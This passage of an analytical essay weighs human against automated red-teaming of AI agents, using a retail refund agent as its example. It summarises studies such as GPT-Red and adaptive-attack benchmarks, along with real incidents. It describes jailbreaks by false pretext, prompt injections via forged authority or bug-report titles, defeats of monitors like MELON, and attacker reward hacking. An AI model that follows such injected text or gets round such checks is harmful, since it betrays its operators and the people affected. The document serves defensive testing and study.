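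A factor of ten still makes a big difference to the retailer. A thief with 1,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once if the success rate is 0.01%, and a 63% chance if it is 0.1%. Jones and colleagues also assumed that attackers do not adapt and that the queries after release resemble the ones in the test. Their method suits a company that wants to know how often a fixed type of request will go wrong among millions of users, but it is much less useful against one person who reads each refusal and improves the next attempt.

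### When the attacker remembers and the defender does not

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) comes closest to testing the fresh-start version directly. Each of its 21 scenarios has a job for the defending model, a place where the attacker can write, and a rule that a program can check. In one, a coding assistant knows an earlier user's password and must not reveal it. In another, a model that summarises reviews of scientific papers must not accept a paper because its author has slipped in forged scores.

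An attacking model gets up to 15 rounds against the defender. In each round it sees its earlier messages, the defender's replies and the scorer's feedback, then writes a new message. The defender sees only the current message. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each served as both attacker and defender, with five battles per scenario and pairing, or 945 in total. The table gives the share of battles each defender had lost by a given round.

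| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

Jain and colleagues reported rates of 8.3% to 19.0% over 15 rounds in an abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference, and slightly lower rates in the full paper. In both, a test that stopped after one message would have found almost nothing. The rates were still rising at round 15, where Jain and colleagues stopped to limit the amount of computing, so more rounds could have produced higher totals.

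Extra attempts alone could explain some of the rise. To separate their effect from that of learning, Jain and colleagues gave some attackers 15 attempts with no record of earlier ones. Those attackers won none of 36 battles, while attackers who could see their own history won 13 of 36. The experiment covered only three scenarios, and Opus was the attacker in 11 of the 13 wins, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other attackers. But the direction is clear enough to show that the formula for independent attempts can badly underestimate an attacker who learns.

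Giving the defender a memory too helped in another experiment, but mostly in one of its three scenarios. With Opus as the attacker, defenders lost 31 of 54 battles without memory and 17 with it. Twelve of the 14 battles saved came from a scenario in which an assistant had to keep a certain account number out of a list of tasks, where losses fell from 13 in 18 to 1 in 18. Losses fell only from 13 to 11 when defenders had to protect a password, and stayed at five when they faced forged review scores. To benefit from memory, the refund agent would also have to recognize the same thief, who can open another account.

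Jain and colleagues also tested how much attackers gain from practising elsewhere first. They replayed 62 winning sequences of messages three times each against each model. The sequences worked again in 67% of trials against the model they had first beaten, but in only 12% against the other models. Success against other models varied widely, though. Sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 also beat Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those that had beaten Gemini beat GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114. An attacker who practises on the model the defender uses therefore has a considerable advantage, and one who practises on a different model might still succeed.

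The results on using several attackers are less persuasive. The three attacking models together produced 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct winning inputs as the best single attacker, or up to 2.4 times in the ICML abstract. But they also fought three times as many battles, and any two inputs that weren't identical counted as distinct, though freely written messages are almost never identical. The published counts show a smaller gain in the number of scenarios broken. Opus alone broke 7 scenarios against itself, 8 against GPT-5.4 and 9 against Gemini, while all three attackers together broke 7, 9 and 12.

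In one scenario that Opus failed to break in the main experiment, the attacker tried to talk an assistant running a game shop into giving items away. When Jain and colleagues later ran more battles, Opus broke that scenario against Gemini in 10 of 15. Some of the apparent benefit of a varied team therefore came from making more attempts.

The choice of scoring rule also changed the ranking of the defenders. The main rules mostly checked particular parts of a reply. When Jain and colleagues searched the whole reply for protected information, Opus's losses rose from 25 to 48 out of 315 and GPT-5.4's from 30 to 34, which put Opus behind GPT-5.4. But broad searches produce false positives. In *Securing Agents in the Wild*, a talk about a related competition, Jain warned that keyword matching often counts a safe refusal as a successful attack.

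That competition gave every team the same model, gpt-oss-20b, and let them write their own instructions and code around it. The best-protected defender lost 6% of its battles and the worst-protected lost 32%, so a vendor's test of the model alone would reveal little about either product. The competition's attackers were programs, as in the main experiment, and Jain and colleagues note that attacking models sometimes refuse to try a strategy that a human red-teamer would. That is a reason to believe premise 5, though they didn't measure it.

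### Machine attackers outside the laboratory

Human attackers are a well-known threat, but the evidence on machine attackers is newer and has changed quickly. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that its coding tool, Claude Code, did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

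The operators first got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to work for cybersecurity firms that were running defensive tests. People fooled an AI product and then used it to attack other systems, so testing against only human or only machine attackers would have missed part of the campaign. The operators had to check Claude's results because it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work. Anthropic later wrote that the campaign used about as many techniques as medium-risk attackers do, but differed in having an agent link the stages together.

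A machine attacked an AI product more directly in February 2026. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) describes a GitHub account that called itself an autonomous agent and attacked at least seven open-source projects. It attacked one project six times in 18 hours, and only the last two attempts worked. On another, it tried to manipulate an AI code reviewer by replacing the project's instruction file, which is an indirect prompt injection. The reviewer, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused this and a subtler second attempt. Even if it had obeyed, its permissions would not have let it change any files.

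Sharma co-founded StepSecurity, which sells protection against such attacks, and the account's own description isn't enough to confirm how much a person was helping. But Datadog, one of the companies attacked, describes the events similarly in *TeamPCP hitting supply chains, AI agents leveling up* (Datadog Security Labs, 2026) and says its own AI reviewer flagged the malicious change.

As late as September 2026, Google's threat analysts had "not yet observed" attackers using fully autonomous pipelines, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). By mid-November they had found one on a server exposed to the internet, as Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports. A program on the server compared the code of popular web applications before and after a security patch, worked out what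 the patch had fixed, wrote an attack and launched it at sites that might not have updated. A comment in one file described this as a pilot. The same article reports an FBI warning that attackers had used another automated tool, ARTEX, against banks, hospitals and government bodies since at least August. Such tools change tactics in response to what a target does, although for now they are noisy and fairly easy to detect.

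Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* reports that another agent spent more than two weeks attacking a European telecoms company. When security software blocked one of its methods, the agent switched to another without waiting for its operator. The researchers who found the agent's files don't say whether they checked its claims of stolen data with the victims.

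These cases show that machine attackers retry and adapt against computer systems in general. They are much weaker evidence about products like the refund agent, because nearly all the machines were exploiting outdated software and stolen passwords. In the one documented case where a machine tried to talk an AI product into misbehaving, the machine failed twice. That may mean that AI products are hard to fool in this way, or that few of them yet control anything worth stealing. The second explanation should worry the retailer more, because it is about to put an AI product in charge of refunds.

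### Patches, bans and limits

The owner of a hosted product usually gets more than one chance, because it can watch conversations, limit attempts, change a filter or switch the product off. Datadog deployed emergency fixes within nine hours of the February attack. Anthropic took ten days to map the espionage campaign and banned accounts as it found them. Google argues that defenders know their own systems better than an intruder does, and can use the same AI tools to look for holes and respond to attacks.

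This objection holds for many harms. Suppose a program sends the refund agent 1,000 messages overnight, 0.5% of them work, and each success pays $200. The chance of at least one theft is 99%, but the expected loss is 1,000 × 0.5% × $200 = $1,000. A daily limit on total refunds would also cap the worst-case loss. When only money is at stake and the shop can afford to lose some of it, the shop should consider how much it will lose before someone notices, rather than the chance of at least one success.

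Speed matters more when the harm is large. In the worst of the February attacks, the bot stole a credential from Trivy, a widely used security scanner, and used it to take over the project. Sharma found that the first unauthorised change came 19 minutes after the theft, so a nine-hour response would have been far too slow. The attacker then deleted years of published releases.

A quick repair may also fix less than its author thinks. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling their defending models to distrust late additions that contradict the original material. Successful attacks fell from 110 to 70 in 270 battles. In two scenarios that relied on fake authority, successes dropped from 13 and 10 to zero. But the password leaked as often as before, in 18 of 45 battles.

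Bans help less than they seem to. A shop can ban a thief's account, and an AI vendor can ban a criminal from using its model to write attacks, but criminals have ways around a vendor's ban. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) describes an agent that relied on other people's exposed AI services for its reasoning, which hid its operators from the vendors who might have banned them. Google's analysts also found underground shops reselling access to models, some for as little as $0.10 per million tokens, the word fragments vendors charge for.

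How well the shop's ban works depends on how much a new account costs. If the shop locks an account after five odd messages and each message has a 0.5% chance of success, a thief has a 2.5% chance per account and needs 28 accounts to reach even odds. That deters a thief who must buy something to open an account, but not one who can sign up with free email addresses. Google's incident responders investigated a mass password theft, completed in under six hours, in which an AI agent automatically switched its internet addresses.

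### A test is only as strong as its testers

A defender gets only one chance after release, so it is better to lose in a test first, but a weak tester may never make the defender lose. In the main experiment by Jain and colleagues, Opus won 53 of its 315 battles as an attacker, and GPT-5.4 won 17. A company that had tested the same defenders with GPT-5.4 alone would have reported a failure rate of 5%, although Opus beat them 17% of the time with the same budget. Nasr and colleagues likewise found, on a larger scale, that stronger attacks expose more failures when they broke twelve published defences.

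This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a pass as permission to release. It weakens the case for testing much less, because a successful attack by a weak tester still reveals a real hole that the company can repair. But the one-chance argument may encourage overconfidence if a manager comes to believe that a product that passed the test has already survived its one chance.

### Where one loss is final

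The argument is strongest for models with published parameters. Once people have downloaded copies, the developer can't patch them, monitor their use, limit the number of attempts or ban anyone. An attacker can practise on an exact copy for as long as they like. It therefore makes sense to test these models hard before release, with both human and machine attackers, while the developer can still fix any weaknesses.

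The owner of a hosted product can prevent further leaks of private data but can't take back what strangers have already seen. Stolen credentials can be almost as bad, because the thief may use them before anyone notices. Tenki, a company that sells AI code review, describes an attack on the coding tool Cline in February 2026. Attackers hid instructions in the title of a bug report, used them to steal a publishing token, and released an unauthorised version of the software. The maintainers withdrew it within eight hours. It installed only a harmless program, but the attackers could have shipped a harmful one to everyone who updated in that time.

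Whether a shop can recover a payment depends on the payment method. It can often recover a refund to the card that paid for the order, but it has little hope of recovering an instant transfer to a stranger's bank account. The one-chance argument is weak for rude replies, small discounts and refunds given a day or two past the deadline, and the retailer can reasonably learn about those from live customers.

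The retailer can also make some harms recoverable that would otherwise be final. If the payment software holds every refund above $50 for 24 hours, and someone reviews the queue each morning, the shop gets a second chance to stop every large theft. Honest customers also have to wait a day for these refunds.

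## The view that machine attackers can do most of the testing

The argument for relying mainly on machines starts with a shortage of people. The retailer's two specialists can't run the tens of thousands of trials that its refund agent needs. Supporters want people to choose what to protect, set the limits and read the results, while programs write and send nearly all the attacks. The best evidence for this view comes from GPT-Red, OpenAI's attacking model.

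### The reasons for relying on machines

Cost is the simplest reason for this view. Suppose a specialist needs ten minutes to write a serious attack, read the reply and decide what to change. Sixty hours is then enough for 360 attempts. If a machine attempt costs two cents in model fees, the 39,600 attempts in the retailer's plan cost $792. The ten minutes and the two cents are invented figures, and a good specialist wastes fewer attempts than a program does. But a specialist's attempt would have to be 110 times as likely to work as a machine's for the two methods to have the same expected number of successes.

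Machines also make it easier to compare versions of a product. If a human team attacks the agent in March and again in September, it will have learned new tricks and may have lost its best member, so a lower success rate in September is hard to interpret. A program can attack both versions from the same starting point with the same budget. OpenAI had GPT-Red attack each of its models from GPT-5.3 onwards in the same scenarios, and the success rate fell with every release. The retailer could also run a program the morning after its vendor changes the model, when specialists are unlikely to be free.

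The strongest reason to use machine attackers is that they help developers repair models. Developers harden models through adversarial training, in which they attack a model while it is still learning and reward it for resisting. OpenAI argues that exercises with people take too long to organise and yield too few examples for this. A model trained on a small set of attacks learns to recognise those attacks but stays vulnerable to others. A program can keep producing new attacks, and developers can train the model on every weakness it finds. The retailer doesn't train models, but it benefits if its vendor does this well.

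The usual objection used to be that machine attackers produced only a narrow range of attacks, a weakness that Perez and colleagues found in 2022 and OpenAI still reported in 2024. Much of GPT-Red's training is meant to overcome it.

### How GPT-Red learns to attack

OpenAI gives GPT-Red a narrow threat model. GPT-Red may change one tool response, meaning one piece of information the defender receives through a tool, or a small set of ordinary files. In the retailer's case, that could be the body of a single email, but not the agent's instructions or the refund software. GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the original text it will alter. OpenAI chooses where the attack goes and its goal, such as leaking simulated private data, running untrusted code or deleting a folder.

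GPT-Red can test and revise an attack before submitting it. It saves a draft in a file and calls a tool that inserts the draft, runs the defender and returns what the defender did. Often the tool also returns judges' scores and the probabilities that the defender assigned to its words. GPT-Red can revise and retest the draft up to a set limit, and only its final submission counts. To measure how much revision helps, OpenAI tested an attacking model without GPT-Red's training under two conditions, with the same number of queries in each. The model succeeded more often when it could see its earlier attempts than when it started afresh each time, and the gap widened as the number of queries grew. Jain and colleagues also found that attackers do better when they keep a memory of earlier attempts.

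GPT-Red can also write programs to rehearse its attacks. In one harmless exercise, the defender had to label a message by the first car brand in it. GPT-Red wrote a script that tried five wordings five times each. Four fooled the defender every time, and GPT-Red submitted one of them.

GPT-Red learned to attack through self-play, in which attacker and defender train together and each improves by facing the other. *Chasing Moving Targets* (2025) used an earlier version of the idea, in which a single model alternated between the two roles. OpenAI instead trained GPT-Red against a group of defenders. In each round, the training system picks a task, a defender, a place for the attack and a goal. GPT-Red rehearses and submits an attack, the system inserts it, and the defender carries on with its task. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, then updates both sides.

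The reward rules shape what each side learns:

- In a prompt injection task, GPT-Red earns its reward only if the attack stays within the threat model and reaches the goal. The defender must ignore the injected instruction and also finish the user's original task. A refund agent trained this way couldn't earn full marks by refusing every refund.
- In a direct injection task, a program often checks whether the defender broke a fixed rule, such as never revealing a PIN.
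- In a jailbreak task, a judge measures how close the reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. GPT-Red tries to raise that score and the defender tries to lower it.

An attacker that learns from rewards will also look for ways to cheat. It might change the format of a search tool that no outsider could alter. Programs and language models therefore check each submission, and an invalid attack earns no reward. For jailbreaks, OpenAI also rejects conversations that no plausible user would have and attacks that merely ask for a translation of forbidden material they already contain. After reading examples, OpenAI judged the checks on prompt injections highly effective. But some successes in the direct injection tasks come from faulty scoring. In one example, the defender had orders never to use emoji or pictograms, the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the scoring program was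 set to count the Chinese characters as a breach. OpenAI says its attacking models often use such tricks.

To keep the attacker from repeating itself, OpenAI mainly trained it against a group of defenders. With only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When OpenAI trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders and tried each attack that beat one of them on the other eight, many failed, so the attacker had learned to look for each model's own weaknesses. Training the attacker and defenders together also helped. Attackers trained against a defender that never changed became good at beating it but did worse against others. Defenders became robust faster, and ended up more robust, when they trained against an attacker that was also learning.

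OpenAI built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, then its best model, and used roughly as much computing to train it as for the final reinforcement learning stage of one of its recent commercial models. It calls this the largest documented safety training run. Few other organisations could repeat it, and a retailer certainly couldn't.

### GPT-Red against people and working products

To compare GPT-Red with human attackers, OpenAI used scenarios from a public competition held in late 2025. It removed the human-written attack from each scenario and had its own models write a new one, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human attackers. By contrast, Nasr and colleagues had reported in 2025 that people beat automated search.

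Practice against the defender explains part of the gap between the machine and human attackers. GPT-5.5, without GPT-Red's training, roughly matched the human attackers when it had to write a single attack without querying the defender. It did much better when it could query the defender, and GPT-Red did better still, so the special training also contributed. A test team with an ordinary model and a copy of its own product can therefore get some of the benefit.

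OpenAI also set GPT-Red ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent that ran on GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-Red could switch between tasks as it chose and use what it had learned from earlier ones. GPT-5.5, without GPT-Red's special training, had the same freedom, and each attacker had three runs. The two made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones. Ten tasks are too few to measure the difference precisely, but they suggest that the special training matters most where a weaker tester would stop making progress and report that the product was safe.

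In the office vending machine trial, GPT-Red met all three of its goals against an agent that Andon Labs had built to talk to customers in a workplace chat system. GPT-Red had a description of the agent and rehearsed in simulation before sending the real agent a message with forged signs that it came from a trusted administrator. The agent accepted the message as genuine, and the same method could also work against a refund agent. Software that checked the sender's account would have given the message no special authority. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were still being tested in July 2026. The trial had no human competitors, so it can't show whether a specialist would have done the same in an afternoon.

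GPT-Red has since found prompt injections that led agents to copy the injected text into their own emails and files, according to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026). This kind of failure would matter to a support mailbox, though OpenAI saw it only in simulation.

### Training GPT-5.6 on the attacks

OpenAI built GPT-Red mainly to strengthen its other models, and GPT-5.6 was the first to train on attacks from the finished version. To see whether GPT-5.6 could resist attacks it hadn't trained on, OpenAI ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, then used the weaker half for training and the stronger half for testing. It also kept one dataset from each area of work, and all the tasks in which an agent writes code, out of training. GPT-5.6 withstood more than half of the attacks in each held-out group, and 89% in the group where it did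 best. Faulty labels and ambiguous tasks made a perfect score impossible in some tests, but many of these strong attacks probably did succeed.

OpenAI then had GPT-Red make new attacks on GPT-5.6 in the competition scenarios, where it could query the defender as usual. Fewer than 4% of individual attempts succeeded (the 84% was a rate per scenario). The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* gives the rate as about 3.8% and notes that a sizeable number of attacks would succeed over hundreds of attempts. If the attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of at least one success after 18 attempts and a 98% chance after 100. OpenAI expects real attackers to succeed less often because the exercise left out the filters and other protections around the model.

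A model can also become harder to attack by losing ordinary abilities or refusing legitimate requests. OpenAI tested for this and reports that neither happened with GPT-5.6.

In its last test, OpenAI replayed the human attacks from the competition against GPT-5.6. The grader recorded one success, which a human reviewer found was a mistake, and all the other attacks failed. But people had written these attacks for older models and had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6's replies. The replay therefore can't show how the same people would do if they attacked the new model directly.

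In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran the two kinds of test on GPT-5.6's sister models, Luna and Terra. A standard fixed attack never worked on either model in AgentDojo, a public set of 629 injection tests, so that attack alone would have made both look immune. An attacker trained against each model succeeded in 41.7% of single attempts on Luna and 10.4% on Terra.

### What the GPT-Red results leave open

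OpenAI cautions that beating the competition's human attackers doesn't make GPT-Red universally better than people. People may, for example, think of scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red doesn't try. This is a real limitation because, under the threat model, OpenAI gives GPT-Red the place and goal of the attack. GPT-Red can then test whether any text in a given email will make the refund agent pay a stranger, but someone else must first notice that a stranger can write in the email, the returns form, or the name on a customer's account.

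GPT-Red also had more access than most real attackers, who see the agent's replies at most. It often saw word probabilities, sometimes saw everything the defender did, and had a simulation of the vending machine. The extra access helps testers find more holes in the same number of hours, but it also means the 84% figure doesn't measure the danger from ordinary criminals or fairly compare people with machines.

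Nearly all these figures come from OpenAI, which built the attacker, trained the defenders and sells the result. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that criminals can't use it, a sensible precaution that also prevents outsiders from rerunning the tests. OpenAI's paper names GPT-5.2 as the first model trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors, but its announcement names GPT-5.3, a discrepancy that affects comparisons between models.

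GPT-Red has also had less training with images, attacks spread over several messages, and jailbreaks. The gap in multi-message attacks matters to the retailer because dishonest customers will argue with its agent for as long as they can.

### Other machine attackers of 2026

Three other teams trained or organised machine attackers in 2026 with far fewer resources, and their published results show where such attackers succeed and fail.

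Yin and colleagues, of Pennsylvania State and Purdue universities, started with an open model of only four billion parameters. Their attacker could send queries to its target but saw neither parameters nor word probabilities, which is closer to a real outsider's position than GPT-Red's was. They ran into a problem that they call a cold start. An attacker learns by comparing attempts that work with attempts that fail, so a batch in which every attempt fails teaches it nothing. If each attempt has a probability *s* of working, a batch of *K* attempts contains both outcomes with probability

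1 − (1 − *s*)^*K* − *s*^*K*

If each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, a batch of ten has a 40% chance of containing at least one success when *s* is 5%, but only a 0.1% chance when *s* is 0.01%. The attacker could therefore train against a strong model for a long time without learning anything.

Their solution was to train the attacker on progressively tougher targets, each of which it could already beat occasionally. They measured the results on AgentDyn, a set of 560 injection tests in shopping, software and everyday tasks. The table gives the share of tests in which at least one of ten attempts worked.

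| Targets in training, in order | Success against Luna | Success against Terra |
|---|---|---|
| The final target only | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, then Luna | 1.4% | not reported |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna | 87.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5-nano, then Terra | not reported | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra | 93.8% | 45.0% |

The same small model, trained the same way, could make Terra look completely secure or very vulnerable, depending on the order of its practice targets. If a company reports that its own machine attacker had a success rate of zero, the attacker may simply have failed to learn during training.

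The 45.0% total includes the software tests, the only ones Yin and colleagues trained on. On the shopping tests, the figure against Terra was 31.7%. Single attempts on Terra worked 18.3% of the time, which would give 87% over ten tries if every test were equally hard. The actual figure was about half that, so attacks succeeded easily on some tests and failed every time on others. More attempts of the same kind would therefore help less than this calculation predicts.

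The trained attacker also worked on models it had not been trained against. Within ten attempts, it succeeded in 47.3% of tests against the newer GPT-6-Luna, 21.8% against Gemini 3.6 Flash and 95.4% against DeepSeek V4 Flash. Further training against one of Meta's models, Muse Spark 1.2, raised its success rate on that model from 35.5% to 82.3%, and the improved attacker then succeeded in 73.9% of tests against that model's successor. These results support testing every release afresh, because testers can reuse an earlier attacker instead of building a new one, although thieves can reuse one too.

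These results don't directly contradict OpenAI's. OpenAI's published rates for direct injections are for Sol, another model in the GPT-5.6 family, and OpenAI tested at a high reasoning setting, while Yin and colleagues used a medium one. The scenarios also differed. Still, an outside team with a small open model broke close relatives of the model that OpenAI presents as its most robust, which suggests that GPT-Red's training run hadn't covered everything a modest attacker could find.

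Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, tested which model should diagnose why an attack failed and which should write the next one, without training a new attacker. They ran the attacks on simulated business software, where a program checked whether the agent had carried out the malicious goal. Attacks succeeded on 57.3% of tasks when a separate model did both jobs, 63.2% when the target diagnosed its own resistance and a separate model wrote the next attack, and 46.2% when the target did both jobs.

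The target is a good critic of failed attacks because it still has the instructions, tool results and reasoning that led it to resist. Without that reasoning, attack success fell by 6 to 17 percentage points. The target is a poor attacker partly because it often refuses the job. Refusals rose from 13.9% of tasks to 47.8% when it had to write the next attack against itself. A test team can therefore question the agent after each failed attack. It should also record how often its own attacking model refuses, because a low success rate may only reflect those refusals.

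The arrangement with the better average did worse on a kind of task that matters to the retailer. In the benchmark's telecoms tasks, an indirect injection tries to obtain a refund that policy forbids. With that arrangement, attack success on these tasks fell for all three agent set-ups, from 100% to 81%, from 52% to 33% and from 62% to 29%. Each percentage seems to rest on only about 20 tasks, so the drops may be partly chance. But a shop that picked its machine attacker by average score could easily have picked the wrong one for refunds. Kang and colleagues also give the number of attempts allowed only in their supplementary material, so their 63.2% can't be compared with a ten-attempt figure.

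A general-purpose attacker would accept any goal in plain language, so the retailer would not have to choose. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) tried to build one at NVIDIA from an open model with eight billion parameters. A larger model turned each goal into concrete examples, ways of disguising the request and criteria for scoring the replies. Training raised the attacker's success rate from 33.89% to 85% on the kinds of goal it had practised, but only from 20.87% to 29.35% on unfamiliar goals. Another version reached 37.8% on the unfamiliar goals. A language model scored the practised goals and fixed programs scored the unfamiliar ones, so some of the difference may come from the scoring. The targets were also small open models, far weaker than anything a vendor would sell the retailer in 2026.

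Training didn't make the attacks more varied either. On average, the untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more diverse than those of the best trained attackers. When the team added a reward for variety, some versions improved and others collapsed. Padmakumar and colleagues call machine testing a complement to human testing, and hope to find out whether such an attacker helps people explore a model's behaviour more widely.

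On some unfamiliar goals, both the trained and the untrained attackers scored zero because the model that prepared the instructions had changed the goal so much that the attacker pursued one thing while the scorer checked for another. If an overnight run against the refund agent produces no successes in one of the retailer's twelve scenarios, someone should read a few of the attempts to check that the program was trying to get a refund.

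## The view that human attackers are still needed

Someone has to notice when an overnight run has pursued the wrong goal, and people who want to keep human attackers at the centre of testing think a good tester notices much more. For example, one of the retailer's specialists might try to talk the refund agent into paying for a kettle she never bought. The agent refuses, but mentions that staff check receipts only for orders above $50. A program that scores payments would discard the attempt because the agent paid nothing, but the specialist would write down the limit and come back with twenty small claims.

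Supporters of this view argue that people invent kinds of attack that machines don't try, understand what counts as harm in a particular field, and spot failures nobody thought to score. Microsoft's red team uses automation but still considers the human element crucial.

Nasr and colleagues find support for the first claim in the history of two fields. In computer security, attackers use automated tools, but new attacks come mainly from human ingenuity, except where the problem is a simple search such as guessing passwords. Researchers who studied image-recognition systems found the opposite: algorithms that needed little computing power fooled those systems far better than any person could. Researchers then expected algorithms to beat people at attacking language models too. By October 2025, Nasr and colleagues thought that language models were more like computer security. Automated attacks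 on the models were slow and expensive, and human experts routinely did better.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

They tested this on twelve published defences, most of which had reported success rates near zero for attackers. They used four families of adaptive attack, all of which propose an attack, score it, keep the best and revise:

- Gradient attacks need full access to the model's internals. A program calculates which change to the input would push the model towards the forbidden output, then looks for real words close to that change. Small changes in wording have large and unpredictable effects, so these attacks are still unreliable.
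- Reinforcement-learning attacks use a language model to write candidates. After each score, the training process adjusts the attacking model so that better candidates become more likely.
- Search attacks leave the attacking model unchanged and keep a growing pool of attempts. One language model writes variations on the best ones, and another grades the results from 1 to 10.
- Human attacks came from an online contest with more than 500 participants.

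Nasr and colleagues chose whichever attack seemed most likely to work on each defence, so the figures below show whether each defence could fail but don't rank them.

| How the defence works | Defences | What the automated attacks achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Adds text to the model's input | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for the first two; 98% for RPO |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%; every case tested; 96% |
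| Puts a separate filter in front of or behind the model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three; 71% for PIGuard |
| Runs a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel failed in every case; up to 95% for MELON |

MetaSecAlign reported that a fixed attack succeeded 2% of the time. The filters also interfered with ordinary tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of them without Protect AI's filter and 39% with it.

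The underlying model mattered as well. When GPT-5 Mini was the defender, the fixed attack never worked, and the search attack succeeded in 47% to 81% of scenarios, depending on the defence. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget would raise those rates, but didn't test this.

Tests of the MELON defence show how much an attacker gains from knowing how a defence works. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions in both runs. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time without this information. When the researchers gave the attacking program the details, it produced attacks that worked only in the real run, and the rate rose to 95%. They recommend giving human testers the same information and urge anyone who designs a defence to spend some time trying to break it by hand.

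The researchers left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because their attacks could not have succeeded in most of the scenarios.

### The contest and the 29 scenarios

Contestants wrote the text that an attacker would hide in material the agent reads. They faced ten models and five defences, didn't know which model they were attacking, and weren't told that a defence might be in place. The top seven contestants shared $14,600. The organisers also paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, and a rival could take that prize by finding a shorter one. These prizes kept people working after their first success, but some of that work must have gone into trimming words, which a real attacker has no reason to do.

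The contest produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching, 69 on MELON, and 123 on the filters in their strictest setting.

Human contestants and the search attack had 29 scenarios in common. At least one contestant succeeded in each, while the search attack succeeded in 20 (69%) with up to 800 queries per scenario. The best contestant needed as few as 50 queries.

The gap is much smaller when individual people are compared with the program. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the other two did worse.

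Nasr and colleagues point out that hundreds of people competed against a single run of the search. A crowd can reach 100% even if no one in it is exceptional. If 400 people each had a 1% chance in some scenario, the chance that at least one of them succeeded would be 98%. The program's results varied a lot from run to run, but only one run counted. If its nine failures were just bad luck, two fresh runs would have brought its total to about 97%. If those scenarios needed an idea that the program couldn't produce, more runs would have added nothing. The experiment can't distinguish these two explanations. People also put more effort into some scenarios than others.

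The search program tried many disguises, formats and languages, but the researchers noticed no entirely new strategy when they looked through its attacks. This favours the view that human attackers are still needed, but the researchers describe it as an impression, and they didn't check the human attacks for novelty in the same way.

The contest's tables appear to contradict the 100% figure. They list a success rate of 0.0% for GPT-5 on one travel task, both with and without Protect AI's filter. This is probably because a contestant scored only if the agent carried out the attack and also finished the user's task, whereas the main comparison counted the attack alone. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 28.8% of attempts without Spotlighting and 43.7% with it, a difference that probably reflects who was attacking, and when, more than the defence.

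The two researchers who organised the contest came from HackAPrompt, which runs prompt-hacking competitions, so they had some interest in people doing well. But colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind built the machine attackers that lost, and the researchers' joint conclusion is modest. They call human attacks "a valuable complement to automated attacks" and say that testers can't yet rely entirely on machines.

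### What larger contests add

Most of the data on how people attack AI agents comes from contests run by Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security testing. In its spring 2025 contest, nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and more than 62,000 worked. The success rate per attempt ranged from 1.47% to 6.49%, depending on the model.

In *Agent Red-Teaming*, Croft interviews a contestant who tied for the most distinct successes, with 924. His method worked on every model except Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and he spent several hours rewording it for that model without success. He then dropped the method and ran a harmless test of whether the model would mistake text planted in a product description for a message from the user. It did, and ten minutes later he had a working attack. A program that only varies its best attempts could easily have kept rewording. In another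 scenario, though, the same contestant had Claude write an attack of more than 4,000 words, so the successes that contests credit to people are partly the work of machines.

The most detailed study is *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). It covers a three-week contest in which 464 participants attacked 13 models across 41 scenarios. In each scenario, an agent used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly all the scenarios, leave no sign of it in its final reply. The refund agent, for example, would have to send a shopper's refund to a stranger while politely answering the shopper's question about delivery. A program checked the agent's actions, and a language model judged the reply.

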